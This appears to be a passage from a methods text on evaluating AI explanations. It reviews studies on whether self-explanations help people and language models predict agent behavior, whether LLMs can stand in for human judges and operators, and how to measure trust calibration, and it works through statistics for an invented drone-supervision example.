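The same kind of test, called counterfactual simulatability, is now common for language models' explanations of their own answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3 answered the questions and explained their answers, either by reasoning step by step or by justifying the answer afterwards. Readers then predicted the model's answer to a follow-up question, first without the explanation and then with it.

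Researchers used seven sets of follow-up questions to test whether the result depends on how the questions are constructed. Language models wrote three of the sets freely. Each of the other four sets used one controlled change: replacing a key term, changing a quantifier such as "all" to "some", adding a supporting fact, or reversing an assumption in the question.

Two language models served as readers. Explanations raised the weaker one's prediction accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger one's by about 15. The stronger reader often predicted well without help, so it had less to gain. Readers could decline to guess, so part of these gains may be due to their attempting more questions. Step-by-step reasoning was no more useful than justifications written afterwards, which fits the view that an explanation can aid prediction without being faithful.

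The 28 people in the study gained much less. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence on a five-point scale rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Accuracy rose by 6 points on questions with an added fact, stayed the same on follow-ups written by Llama-3.3, and fell by 2 points on those written by GPT-3.5. With 700 questions in each phase, a rough interval for the overall change is about −3 to 7 points if the answers are treated as independent. The human results therefore do not establish that explanations improved prediction, although Hong and Roth conclude that they did so consistently for people as well as models. The results are better evidence that explanations made people more confident.

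The participants' written reasons suggest that people did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. One explanation mentioned that only eligible students receive free school lunches, and a participant used this to predict the model's answer about who is guaranteed lunch. Explanations were of little use when the follow-up changed a condition they had not covered. Some explanations misled people who had been right before. One that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs led a participant to assume that the model would call police work dangerous. E would be hard for such readers to use, because it lists cases and leaves them to work out the criterion.

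Readers also tended to repeat the model's original answer. Explanations usually reduced this tendency in the language-model readers, by up to 30 points where the original answer was wrong. Hong and Roth count the reduction as a benefit, but it helps only if the model being predicted also changes its answer, because the reader's task is to predict that model's answer, not the correct one. An evaluator can account for this tendency by reporting the score a reader would get by always repeating the agent's last action.

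Studies disagree about whether self-explanations help. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that they improved predictions of recent models' behavior, using naturally occurring variations of questions in seven domains. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that two models' ordinary explanations did not improve predictions by five language-model readers, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. When the researchers trained the two models to explain themselves better, the new explanations helped weak readers but hurt strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong and misled readers who would have done better without them. The researchers suggest that different tasks may explain why their results differ from those of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Results from one reader and one set of questions are not enough to support a general claim that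 an explanation helps people predict the agent.

### The drone in 200 new situations

In the invented drone case, the evaluator takes 200 held-out situations and changes the battery level or the wind in each, then runs the drone's software on the changed versions to get the correct answers. In every trial, the same stand-in reader receives the original situation, the drone's action and one of four texts, and predicts what the drone will do after the change. The control replaces E's 28 flights with 28 real flights from unrelated conditions.

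| Text | Correct predictions | Accuracy | Gain over no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 142 | 71% | – |
| R | 148 | 74% | 3 points |
| E with mismatched flights | 160 | 80% | 9 points |
| E | 166 | 83% | 12 points |

E raises the reader's score by 12 points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 20 points even when the calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent. But unrelated flights produced 9 of those points, perhaps because any list of flights shows which options the drone has, how often it turns back, and that battery and wind matter. Only the other 3 points can be due to the choice of flights, which is what separates E from any other extract from the archive. Comparing only the first and last rows would therefore overstate how much the cited flights taught the reader about the drone.

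Those 3 points may also be chance. The reader answered the same 200 questions with both lists, and many questions are easy or hard whichever list it has. A paired test uses only the questions on which the two lists led to different results. Suppose the results were these:

| | Mismatched flights: right | Mismatched flights: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| E: right | 151 | 15 |
| E: wrong | 9 | 25 |

If the choice of flights made no difference, each of the 24 disagreements would be equally likely to favour either list. A split at least as uneven as 15 to 9 would then occur about 31% of the time, so the result is weak evidence for E. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about −2 to 8 points. If E had led to the right answer on 6 questions where the other list led to a wrong one, and never the reverse, the accuracies would still be 83% and 80%, but a split that uneven would occur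 by chance only about 3% of the time. Because the two percentages are the same in both cases, the evaluator has to keep the answer to every question.

At the first rate of disagreement, the evaluator would need roughly 1,000 situations, spread over many separate days, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points.

Another control could replace the flights with one sentence listing the drone's options and how often it has chosen each. If the reader also scored 80% with that sentence, it would provide most of E's value for prediction and take only five seconds to read.

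### How people's results compare

Even a good score from human readers may not carry over to real decisions. *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems* (Buçinca et al., 2020) compared tasks in which people predict an AI's decision with tasks in which they make a decision with the AI's help. Neither results on the prediction tasks nor people's ratings of trust and preference predicted results on the decision tasks.

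One likely reason is that people study an explanation more closely when they have to predict the AI than when they have a decision to make. The two tasks also require different knowledge, since an operator can predict a turn without knowing whether it is the right choice.

An explanation's format matters as well as its content. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) asked 231 people to predict the moves of a simulated self-driving car on a highway. Participants watched a one-minute video of the car, then four short clips, and after each clip chose the car's next moves from five options. They then repeated the predictions with one of four explanations: a decision tree, a plain text, a simplified text, or a program made of if-else statements. All four described the car's complete policy,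 so none contained more information than the others.

People with the decision tree predicted more accurately than those with either text explanation. After adjusting for other factors, those with the simplified text got about 1.3 fewer of the four questions right than those with the tree, and those with the plain text about 1.1 fewer. Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree, so a team that chose by ratings would have picked an explanation that left people less able to predict the car's behavior.

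This result also suggests a problem with trained predictors. Because all four formats had the same content, a predictor with enough training could probably score about the same with each, and the evaluator would see no reason to prefer the tree. The study supports choosing the format of E by testing people, or at least by consulting published comparisons like this one.

Some of the best evidence that explanations can help people predict a real agent comes from a self-driving car. Researchers at MIT and the car company Motional added a module called CW-Net to the neural network that plans the car's path. It translates the network's internal state into concepts such as "close to cyclist", which the final part of the planner must use to choose a path. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes the results, which appeared in *Nature* in September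 2026. The explanations helped a safety driver on a private track anticipate the car's behavior in surprising situations and significantly improved non-experts' predictions in larger online studies.

*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes two of his team's tests of the car. In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and its operator assumed the cone was the cause. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone, and the display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that did not exist. In the other test, the car stopped for a cyclist, as its driver expected, but the explanations showed that the planner was not taking the cyclist into account and that a separate emergency system was braking. The driver became more cautious around the cyclist after learning this.

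These cases are persuasive because the explanation changed what the driver expected, and further checks confirmed the explanation. But they involve very few drivers, and The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026) points out that researchers have yet to show that the insight comes early enough for a driver to intervene reliably. The car also uses the concepts to make its decisions, so the results do not show that a list of past episodes, or a reason written afterwards, would help as much.

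The cyclist test also shows that someone with a mistaken belief can still predict correctly. Before seeing the explanation, the driver could predict that the car would stop for a cyclist, and would have scored full marks on any test made up of ordinary encounters. Only a situation where the planner and the emergency brake led to different behaviour would have revealed the mistake. To distinguish readers who believe R from those who know the invented drone's battery rule, the evaluator should include many calm days with a weak battery and windy days with a full one, and report accuracy on those days separately.

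## Using language models in place of operators

When no operators are available, a language model can take a person's place in three ways. As a judge, it reads an explanation and rates it. As a participant, it uses the explanation to perform a task, such as predicting the agent's behaviour or deciding whether to override it. As a simulated operator, it exchanges messages with a running agent, so its replies affect what the agent does next. Validating each role requires different human data, and a model that matches people in one role may not match them in another. The drone examples in the table are invented.

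| Role | What the model produces | Human record that could validate it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | A score of 4 out of 5 for the usefulness of E | Ratings that people gave to similar explanations |
| Participant | A decision to order the drone on after reading E | People's answers in the same task, with and without explanations |
| Simulated operator | Questions, acceptances and overrides during a whole flight | Logs of people supervising an agent, with their messages and the outcomes |

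Even a language model judge that matched human ratings perfectly would predict only ratings, and people in the Social Security experiment were as satisfied with placebo explanations as with real ones. Judges that check facts, like the lenient one in the coding sessions, need to be compared against hand-coded claims instead.

### Models as judges of explanations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning*, asked 38 people, GPT-4o and a small Mistral model to distinguish two species of iris using four measurements. They classified six flowers in each of three conditions: with feature scores from LIME, with similar flowers from the training data, and with no explanation. They also rated the explanation, or the lack of one, on five statements about qualities such as usefulness and trustworthiness. The researchers sampled each model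 38 times to match the number of people.

People and both models gave significantly different ratings with an explanation than without one. GPT-4o also rated the two kinds of explanation differently on all five statements, even though its accuracy did not vary significantly between the three conditions. People did not rate the two kinds differently on any statement, but their accuracy did vary significantly between conditions (p = 0.002).

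The 38 samples also varied far less than ratings from 38 people would. The F statistic compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them, and for understandability it was 23 for people and 5,385 for GPT-4o. A value that high means that GPT-4o gave almost the same ratings every time within each condition. An evaluator who counts such samples as separate judges will find nearly any difference statistically significant.

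Wang and colleagues conclude that models can assess explanations effectively through ratings but cannot yet replace people. The first claim is too strong, because they tested whether a model's ratings differed between explanations, and ratings can differ without matching human ratings. Every explanation in the study also supported the correct species, so the results do not show whether a model would notice a misleading one.

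### Models as participants

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) had language models learn to predict the outputs of text classifiers. A model first reads a description of the task, then studies examples of the classifier's decisions with explanations. Finally, it predicts the classifier's decisions on new texts, without explanations that could leak the answers. In the control condition, the model studies the same examples without explanations.

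Scores from different classifiers or datasets are not comparable, so Poché and colleagues count one explanation method as better than another if it leads to more accurate predictions in most experimental settings. They ran 24,560 settings with GPT-4o-mini for about $7, which would be impossible with people. They present the results as an approximation that can justify a later human study, and report that the models ranked the methods consistently. However, the models' rankings could agree with each other and still differ from people's.

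### When a model preserves the human ranking

A model can rank explanations correctly even if all its scores are wrong. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, give a condition for this. Let μ_H(i) be people's average score with explanation i, μ_M(i) the model's average score, and ε(i) = μ_M(i) − μ_H(i) the model's error. The gap between two explanations is then

μ_M(i) − μ_M(j) = [μ_H(i) − μ_H(j)] + [ε(i) − ε(j)].

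The model therefore puts the two in the same order as people whenever

|ε(i) − ε(j)| < |μ_H(i) − μ_H(j)|,

that is, when the difference in the model's errors is smaller than the human difference. An error that is the same for both explanations cancels out, just as a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high still shows which of two rooms is warmer.

Suppose that operators in the invented drone case would make the right decision 70% of the time with E and 66% with R.

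| | With E | With R | Difference in errors | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 70% | 66% | – | E |
| Model 1 | 85% | 83% | 2 points | E |
| Model 2 | 85% | 87% | 6 points | R |
| Model 3 | 85% | 75% | 6 points | E |

Model 1 meets the condition, because 2 is less than 4. Models 2 and 3 do not. Model 3 still gives the right order because its errors exaggerate the advantage of E, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

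A team without operators cannot check the condition directly because it does not know the human difference, but it can still use the same equation. If earlier studies suggest that the model's errors differ by at most B points between conditions, and the model scores more than B points higher with one explanation, then the equation implies that people would also do better with that explanation.

B may be large. It was about 13 points in Hong and Roth's study, where explanations helped the stronger model reader that much more than they helped people. If B is that large here, the 12-point gain that E gave the stand-in reader in the 200 invented situations would not show that E helps people predict the drone.

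### Fourteen models on five human studies

Kenny and colleagues then compared 14 language models with people, using adaptations of five published studies. The table gives Spearman's ρ averaged across models. This rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The last column counts the models whose 95% interval was entirely above zero.

| Task | Items ranked | Average ρ | Models with interval above zero |
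|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching: learn a rule, then answer new questions | 3 conditions | 0.71 | 11 |
| Reliance: predict incomes with or without an AI's advice | 3 conditions | 0.67 | 8 |
| Engagement: say how likely you are to see a recommended film | 6 conditions | 0.76 | 13 |
| Model improvement: edit training data to make a classifier more accurate | 3 conditions | 0.57 | 5 |
| Recourse: say whether you would follow a plan to get a loan | 200 plans | 0.51 | 14 |
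| Overall | – | 0.65 | – |

The reliance task is the closest to the drone case. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They did this alone, with a classifier's prediction and LIME scores, or with the classifier's prediction and two similar people from the training data, whose true incomes were shown. Like E, the last condition cites past cases with known outcomes. In the original study, human participants were most accurate with the similar cases, less accurate alone, and least accurate with the LIME scores.

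Four of the 14 models reproduced this order exactly. Nine swapped two neighbouring conditions, which gives a ρ of 0.5, and one had a tie. The control group had no advice from the classifier, so the task cannot separate the effect of an explanation from that of the advice it came with. A control for E should still include the fact that the drone turned back.

With only three conditions and no ties, ρ can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. A random order gives a positive value half the time and a perfect 1 one time in six. All 14 models had positive values on the reliance task, which is better than chance, but models trained on similar data are not independent tests. A model with a ρ of 0.5 may also have made the error that matters most, which is picking the wrong explanation as best. If operators did best with E, then R, then no explanation, a model that ranked R first and E second would still score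 0.5.

The intervals for single models are often too wide to be useful. On the model improvement task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ρ of 1.00 with an interval from −1.00 to 1.00, which covers every possible result. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each had a ρ of −0.50, with intervals from −1.00 to about 0.5, though both matched the human order perfectly on teaching and reliance. So a model's agreement with people on one task is weak evidence of how well it will agree with them on another.

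The model-improvement task was difficult for the language models. In the original study, 70 healthcare professionals edited training data using one of three dashboards. Each language model had five attempts per run, with feedback after each one. An automated review of 420 fourth attempts found that the models misread the supplied numbers or rules in 21% of them and improved on the best result so far in only 40. In 19 of those 40, the improvement was a single test case out of 116, so a ranking of dashboards based on such small gains could easily change.

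The intervals also leave out some uncertainty, because Kenny and colleagues resampled the models' answers but treated the human rankings as exact. In the teaching study, people's average accuracy was 63.6% with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% with neither, so another group of people might have produced a different order.

The recourse figure measures whether a model is less willing to follow plans that require bigger changes, not whether its ranking matches a human one. People showed a moderate correlation, so a model with a stronger one, such as 0.76, is not necessarily more like them. Without this task, the overall average would be 0.68.

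Kenny and colleagues excluded a second reliance task, in which readers matched short biographies to professions. The models did so well unaided that explanations could help little, a problem known as a ceiling effect. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means the 0.67 comes only from the task that suited the method better.

Models agreed with people more often when the human differences were larger, as the condition predicts. Across 26 pairs of conditions, the correlation between the size of the human difference and the share of models that got the order right was 0.54. The pairs overlap, and 14 of them come from the film study, so this is only a rough pattern.

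Taking more samples from a model makes its own ranking more stable but does not bring the model closer to people. With 100 samples, an average of 93.4% of the comparisons came out the same way as in the model's full data, and with 300 samples 96.7% did. Repeated sampling of one model also does not reproduce differences between people, such as in expertise or attentiveness.

None of the five studies had operators supervising an agent over time. Most of the tasks were separate judgements. Only one involved repeated attempts, and its participants edited a dataset rather than watching an agent they could stop. An operator who has twice made a bad decision by following E may stop reading it, and none of these tasks could show that. Kenny and colleagues recommend their method as a complement to human studies, not a replacement.

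### Simulated users across four countries

A conversation gives a model more opportunities to behave unlike a person. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Simulation* using τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from an online shop's customers and a language model normally plays the customer. The researchers ran each task five times with GPT-4o in both roles and chose 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each played the customer in four of these tasks, with the same agent. They were grouped by country, age and dialect, and most groups had about 40 people.

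The researchers measured the mismatch with a calibration error,

Σᵢ wᵢ |sᵢ(human) − sᵢ(simulated)|,

where sᵢ is the agent's success rate at difficulty level i and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. For US participants the error was 15.1 percentage points. The agent succeeded with them in 30.8% of the tasks where it had never succeeded with simulated users, but in only 39.0% of those where its simulated success rate was 60%. These errors partly cancel in the average, which was 45.2% with people and, because of how the researchers chose the tasks, 50% with simulated users. Someone who compared only the averages would have thought that the simulation was fairly accurate.

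Some of the error on the hardest tasks may be due to chance. A task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, and would then look easier in any later test with people or simulated users. The researchers could have checked this by rerunning the simulation on the chosen tasks. Chance selection does not explain why the agent did so much worse with people on the 60% tasks, or why the error differed between groups that had the same pool of tasks.

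| Participants aged 18–34 | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between the two US dialects was. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A team whose operators speak in different ways would miss this difference if it tested with a single simulated user.

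Conversations with simulated users also failed for different reasons than those with people. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each kind. With simulated users, they blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures and the user alone for 40.0%. With people, they blamed the agent alone for 24.5% and the user alone for 62.2%. A team that relied on the simulation might spend its time fixing the agent's errors and overlook the misunderstandings that cause most failures with real users. Simulated users were also more polite, using phrases like "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people.

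The results also depend on which model plays the person. Over all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The study is good evidence that a simulated person needs validation, but its error figures may not apply to drone supervision, because it tested only one agent in one domain and shoppers are not trained operators.

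### Calibrating a simulated operator on human sessions

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) recorded people in a role closer to an operator's. An agent had to plan work such as delivery routes from incomplete records. Each participant had notes containing the missing facts, for example that one vehicle must return by 10:00. They answered the agent's questions and accepted or rejected its plans. Nineteen people completed 79 sessions and wrote 321 replies.

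When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of human replies rejected it or hinted at the problem without giving the fact needed to correct it. Only 7% of replies did this in the default simulation, where a language model received the notes and the rules for answering, so the agent got far more help than it did from people. The share of plans that were impossible to carry out fell from 48.5% for the agent's first plan to 6.1% for its last with the default simulation, compared with a fall from 32.9% to 7.6% with people. Testing with the default simulation alone would have exaggerated how well the agent recovers from mistakes in normal use.

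An operator of the invented drone might likewise order it to continue without saying why. A default simulated operator would probably add that the wind is about to drop, giving the drone information that a real operator might not have shared.

Tang and colleagues built a calibrated version called CalOp, which produces each reply in three steps:

1. A program draws the type of reply at random, using the rates at which people accepted, rejected, hinted or corrected. It also sets a target length and a limit on the number of facts.
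2. A language model selects the notes that the agent's message asks about.
3. The model writes the reply, using real replies from other tasks as examples of style.

CalOp withheld the correcting fact in 48% of its replies to wrong plans. Across 11 measures, such as length and number of facts disclosed, it differed from the human value by an average of 21%, compared with 40% for the default simulation. When a scripted program questioned CalOp about every note, 1.1% of its answers were wrong or invented.

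This agreement is partly built in, because the program draws its reactions from rates measured in people. Those rates came from nine of the participants, whose replies were also among the 321 used for the comparison. Tang and colleagues had scored several earlier versions on the same measure, and the version they chose had the smallest gap. They acknowledge that the figure does not come from a test on new people. CalOp also has no individual profiles, so it cannot represent one operator who explains everything and another who only writes "no".

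CalOp's replies were more like people's than the default simulation's were, but its outcomes were not always closer to theirs. The agent's final plan was optimal 81.5% of the time with people, 83.3% with the default simulation and 77.3% with CalOp. On a loss scale from 0 for an optimal plan to 1 for an impossible one, the average was 0.117 with people, 0.085 with the default simulation and 0.100 with CalOp. CalOp was closer to people on average loss but not on the share of optimal plans, and the intervals overlap on both measures.

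The main limitation for evaluating explanations is that participants had help judging the plans. Because they were not experts in the tasks, their screen could show a check of each plan against the true conditions. The sessions therefore record how people respond when they can find out that a plan is wrong, but not whether an operator would notice a bad decision or whether an explanation would help. To validate a simulated operator for E, a team would need sessions in which people read explanations of good and bad decisions without such a check.

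### A procedure for the drone

Suppose the team wants to know whether E or R would better help operators decide whether to accept the invented drone's turn. It uses language models as participants, in the following steps:

1. Find published human answers from a similar task with similar explanations. Run each model on that task under the conditions that people had, and record how much its errors differ between conditions. Hold out some of the human data while adjusting the prompts.
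2. Use models from several families and record their exact versions. If possible, leave out the family that runs the agent or wrote the explanations.
3. Give each model the drone's situation and its decision to turn back, followed by no explanation, R, E or the mismatched flights.
4. Look for a ceiling effect. A model that is right 95% of the time without an explanation can gain at most 5 points, so it needs harder situations, chosen in advance.
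5. Report each model's ranking separately, with an interval, based on the number of situations, for every difference that matters.

Invented results for 400 situations might look like this:

| Text | Family A | Family B | Family C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 71% | 94% |
| R | 70% | 75% | 95% |
| Mismatched flights | 72% | 72% | 95% |
| E | 81% | 73% | 95% |

Family A is 11 points more accurate with E than with R, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 17 points if the two sets of answers are independent. If its errors differed by at most 4 points between conditions in the published task, and the drone task resembles that one, this result supports the claim that people would also do better with E, because the whole interval is above 4. Family B is 2 points less accurate with E, with an interval from about −8 to 4, so its results don't show which explanation is better. Family C shows a ceiling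 effect, so its results are not evidence about either explanation.

The team should report all three results, because an average over the families would show E ahead of R by 3 points and hide that the whole advantage came from one family.

### Finding faults in a future operator study

Language models can also help a team prepare a study to run once operators are available, and their answers don't have to match people's for this purpose. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes software that gives a draft study to 50 simulated participants with different backgrounds. The participants reason before they answer, and the software searches that reasoning for signs that they understood a question in different ways.

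One draft survey asked how often people had encountered online content made with AI. Some simulated participants answered "rarely" because they doubted they could recognise such content, while others answered "often" because they thought they could. The question therefore mixed how much AI content people had encountered with how good they thought they were at spotting it. The wording is faulty even if real people would give those answers in different proportions.

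Hazra and colleagues report that the simulations produced more new and high-quality criticisms than pilot studies with people, and that 12 researchers who tried the software on their own studies found it useful. In the drone study, for example, operators could take "Was the turn justified?" to mean either whether turning back was safe or whether it was worth leaving the leg uninspected. The team can split this into two questions before any operator answers it. The team should still try the new wording on a few people, because operators may misread a question in ways that no simulated participant did.

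## Measuring trust calibration from recorded outcomes

Trust calibration compares a person's reliance on an agent with the agent's reliability. Offline, a team can measure the agent's reliability from logs of how its decisions turned out, but it can't measure the person's reliance. The team can assess how much confidence an explanation's text conveys, but no operator has yet accepted or overridden a decision after reading it. A language model's answers in a reliance task don't measure an operator's reliance either.

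In the invented drone case, E conveys confidence through the success rates it reports. An operator who reads that 18 of 20 similar flights ended safely after turning back may well infer a 90% chance that turning back will succeed this time. The team can test offline whether such figures are accurate and how useful they would be to someone who used them perfectly.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

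Suppose the example drone's explanations state a probability of success for each of 100 decisions. The team simulates every decision as if the operator had accepted it, because flight logs would contain no outcome for decisions that operators overrode.

| Stated probability | Decisions | Successes | Actual success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 39 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

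Calibration error is the average gap between stated and actual rates, weighted by the number of decisions. If group b has n_b of the N decisions, an average stated probability c_b and an actual success rate y_b, then

Calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) |y_b − c_b|.

For the drone, this is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.09.

Some of this error may be due to chance. With groups of 40 and 60, even perfectly accurate probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 would produce an average calibration error of about 0.045. The error also depends on the grouping. If the team put all 100 decisions in one group, the average stated probability would be 0.72 and the success rate 0.69, so the error would fall to 0.03 because the overconfidence at 0.9 and the underconfidence at 0.6 partly cancel.

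A low calibration error does not make an explanation useful. If 69% of decisions succeeded and every explanation stated 0.69, the error would be zero, but the operator could not use the explanations to tell good decisions from bad ones. The Brier score accounts for this. It is the average of (c − y)² over all decisions, where c is the stated probability and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score most. A failure stated at 0.9 adds 0.81 to the sum, while one stated at 0.6 adds 0.36.

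The drone's Brier score is 0.222. Always stating 0.69 would score 0.214, which is slightly better. The two confidence levels separate better decisions from worse ones, but the overconfidence at 0.9 outweighs this advantage. Correcting the stated values to 0.75 and 0.65 would lower the score to 0.2115.

### What an ideal operator could gain

Neither score includes the consequences of a decision. Suppose accepting a decision is worth +1 if it succeeds and −2 if it fails, and overriding it is worth 0. If the probability of success is p, accepting is worth an average of p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2, so accepting is better than overriding only when p is above 2/3.

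An operator who accepts everything earns 69 points from the successes and loses 62 from the failures, a net gain of 0.07 per decision. An operator who follows the stated probabilities accepts the 40 decisions at 0.9 and overrides the 60 at 0.6. This earns 30 points and loses 20, a net gain of 0.10 per decision. If the stated probabilities had been accurate, the same policy would have gained 0.28 per decision, so an operator who believed them would expect almost three times the actual gain.

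An ideal operator knows how often each stated probability leads to success and always chooses the better action. This operator accepts at 0.9, where the success rate of 0.75 is above 2/3, and overrides at 0.6, where the rate of 0.65 is below it. The ideal operator therefore also earns 0.10, and nobody who relies on the stated probabilities alone can expect to earn more. A real operator who sometimes chooses the worse action earns less on average. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) says people fall short of this limit by misinterpreting, overweighting or underweighting what an AI recommends. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) likewise gives an upper bound that holds however the person decides, as long as the evaluator has specified the decision problem.

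How much an operator can gain also depends on what they would do without the explanation. The best policy without it is to accept everything, and an operator who already does that can gain at most 0.03 per decision from the stated probabilities. An operator who distrusts the drone and overrides everything earns 0 and could gain up to 0.10. Guo and colleagues similarly define an explanation's theoretical value as the improvement expected if it helped people use all the information available to them. A team can estimate the upper limit from logs, but it needs data on people to know what they would do without the explanation.

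The limit of 0.10 applies only to an operator who has no other information. An operator who can also see the drone's camera feed might do better, and the stated probabilities might then add more than 0.03, or nothing if the camera already shows the same danger. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* therefore considers the combined value of the AI's signal and the person's own information. Some evidence suggests that this kind of calculation predicts human results. In the crowdsourced experiment in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, people improved more over their unaided performance when the AI model had more information that they lacked.

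The same explanations can be useful, useless or harmful depending on the loss from a failure. The last column of this table compares the ideal operator with the better of two fixed policies, accepting everything or overriding everything.

| Loss from a failure | Accept everything | Follow the stated probabilities | Ideal operator | Value of the stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 |
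| 2 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 2.5 | −0.085 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | −0.55 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |

When the loss from a failure is 1, accepting has a positive expected gain at either success rate, so the explanations change nothing. When the loss is 4, accepting has a positive expected gain only above a success probability of 0.8. An operator who believed the stated 0.9 would accept those 40 decisions expecting to gain 0.20 per decision overall, but would lose 0.10. The ideal operator would override everything. The stated probabilities have value only if the loss from a failure is between about 1.9 and 3 times the gain from a success, but the calibration error is 0.09 in every row.

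The estimate of 0.03 is also fragile, because one more success among the 60 decisions stated at 0.6 would have reduced it to zero. A team should therefore choose the best policy on one set of decisions, measure its value on another, and report the result across the range of costs it considers plausible.

### Consistency and predictability

A group's success rate does not show whether a better explanation could separate its good decisions from its bad ones. Of the 40 decisions stated at 0.9, 30 succeeded. If the drone always succeeds in 30 of those situations and always fails in the other 10, an explanation that identified the 10 would let an operator earn 30 points from the group. But if success is random, with a three in four chance in every situation, no description of the situation can help, and the operator can expect only 10 points. Running each decision repeatedly in a simulator would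 show which is true.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure of this property called outcome consistency. Each task t scores (2p_t − 1)², where p_t is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds, and the measure is the average score over all tasks. A task the agent always completes or always fails scores 1, and one it completes half the time scores 0. The 40 drone situations would average 1 if their outcomes were fixed and 0.25 if every outcome were due to chance.

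The researchers tested 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-Bench, running each task five times per model. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, even though the researchers had turned off random sampling wherever the model allowed it. The scale is strict, since four successes in five runs score only 0.36. With so few runs, an agent that succeeded by coin toss would average 0.2 rather than zero. Across runs, agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

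Predictability concerns whether an agent's confidence matches its results. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after it finished a task, then calculated the calibration error, the Brier score and discrimination, which is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on the customer-service tasks, but not on the assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse. So an agent can state the right average confidence and still be poor at identifying which tasks it failed, the information an operator most needs.

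The discrimination score depends on how ties are counted. The 100 drone decisions include 69 successes and 31 failures, which form 2,139 success-failure pairs. The success has the higher stated probability in 630 pairs and the lower in 390, and the other 1,119 are ties. The paper's formula gives no credit for ties, so the score is 0.29, which looks worse than guessing. The usual version gives half credit, which raises the score to 0.56, slightly better than guessing. Explanations with round-number probabilities will produce many ties, so the team should report which version it used.

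An unreliable scorer can also make an agent look overconfident. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-Bench, and Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26 in their main analysis. Agents appeared better calibrated on those 26 than on all 50, because a faulty answer key penalises agents for being confident when they are right.

For the drone, the team should score only the confidence that the explanation conveyed when the operator had to decide, before the outcome was known. A rating made after the task may reflect information the agent did not have when it acted.

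### Simulated trust

Some researchers fill in the missing half of the comparison with a simulated operator whose trust changes with experience. In a simple model, trust T lies between 0 and 1. After a success it rises by a(1 − T), and after a failure it falls by bT, where a and b are learning rates. If the agent succeeds with probability p, trust eventually averages

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The invented drone succeeds 69% of the time. If the learning rates a and b are equal, trust averages 0.69, which matches the drone's reliability and is just above the 2/3 threshold above which accepting is better than overriding. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.3, so that the simulated operator reacts more strongly to failures, trust averages 0.43 and the operator will tend to override. The drone and its outcomes are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the learning rates, which a log of the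 drone's performance does not contain.

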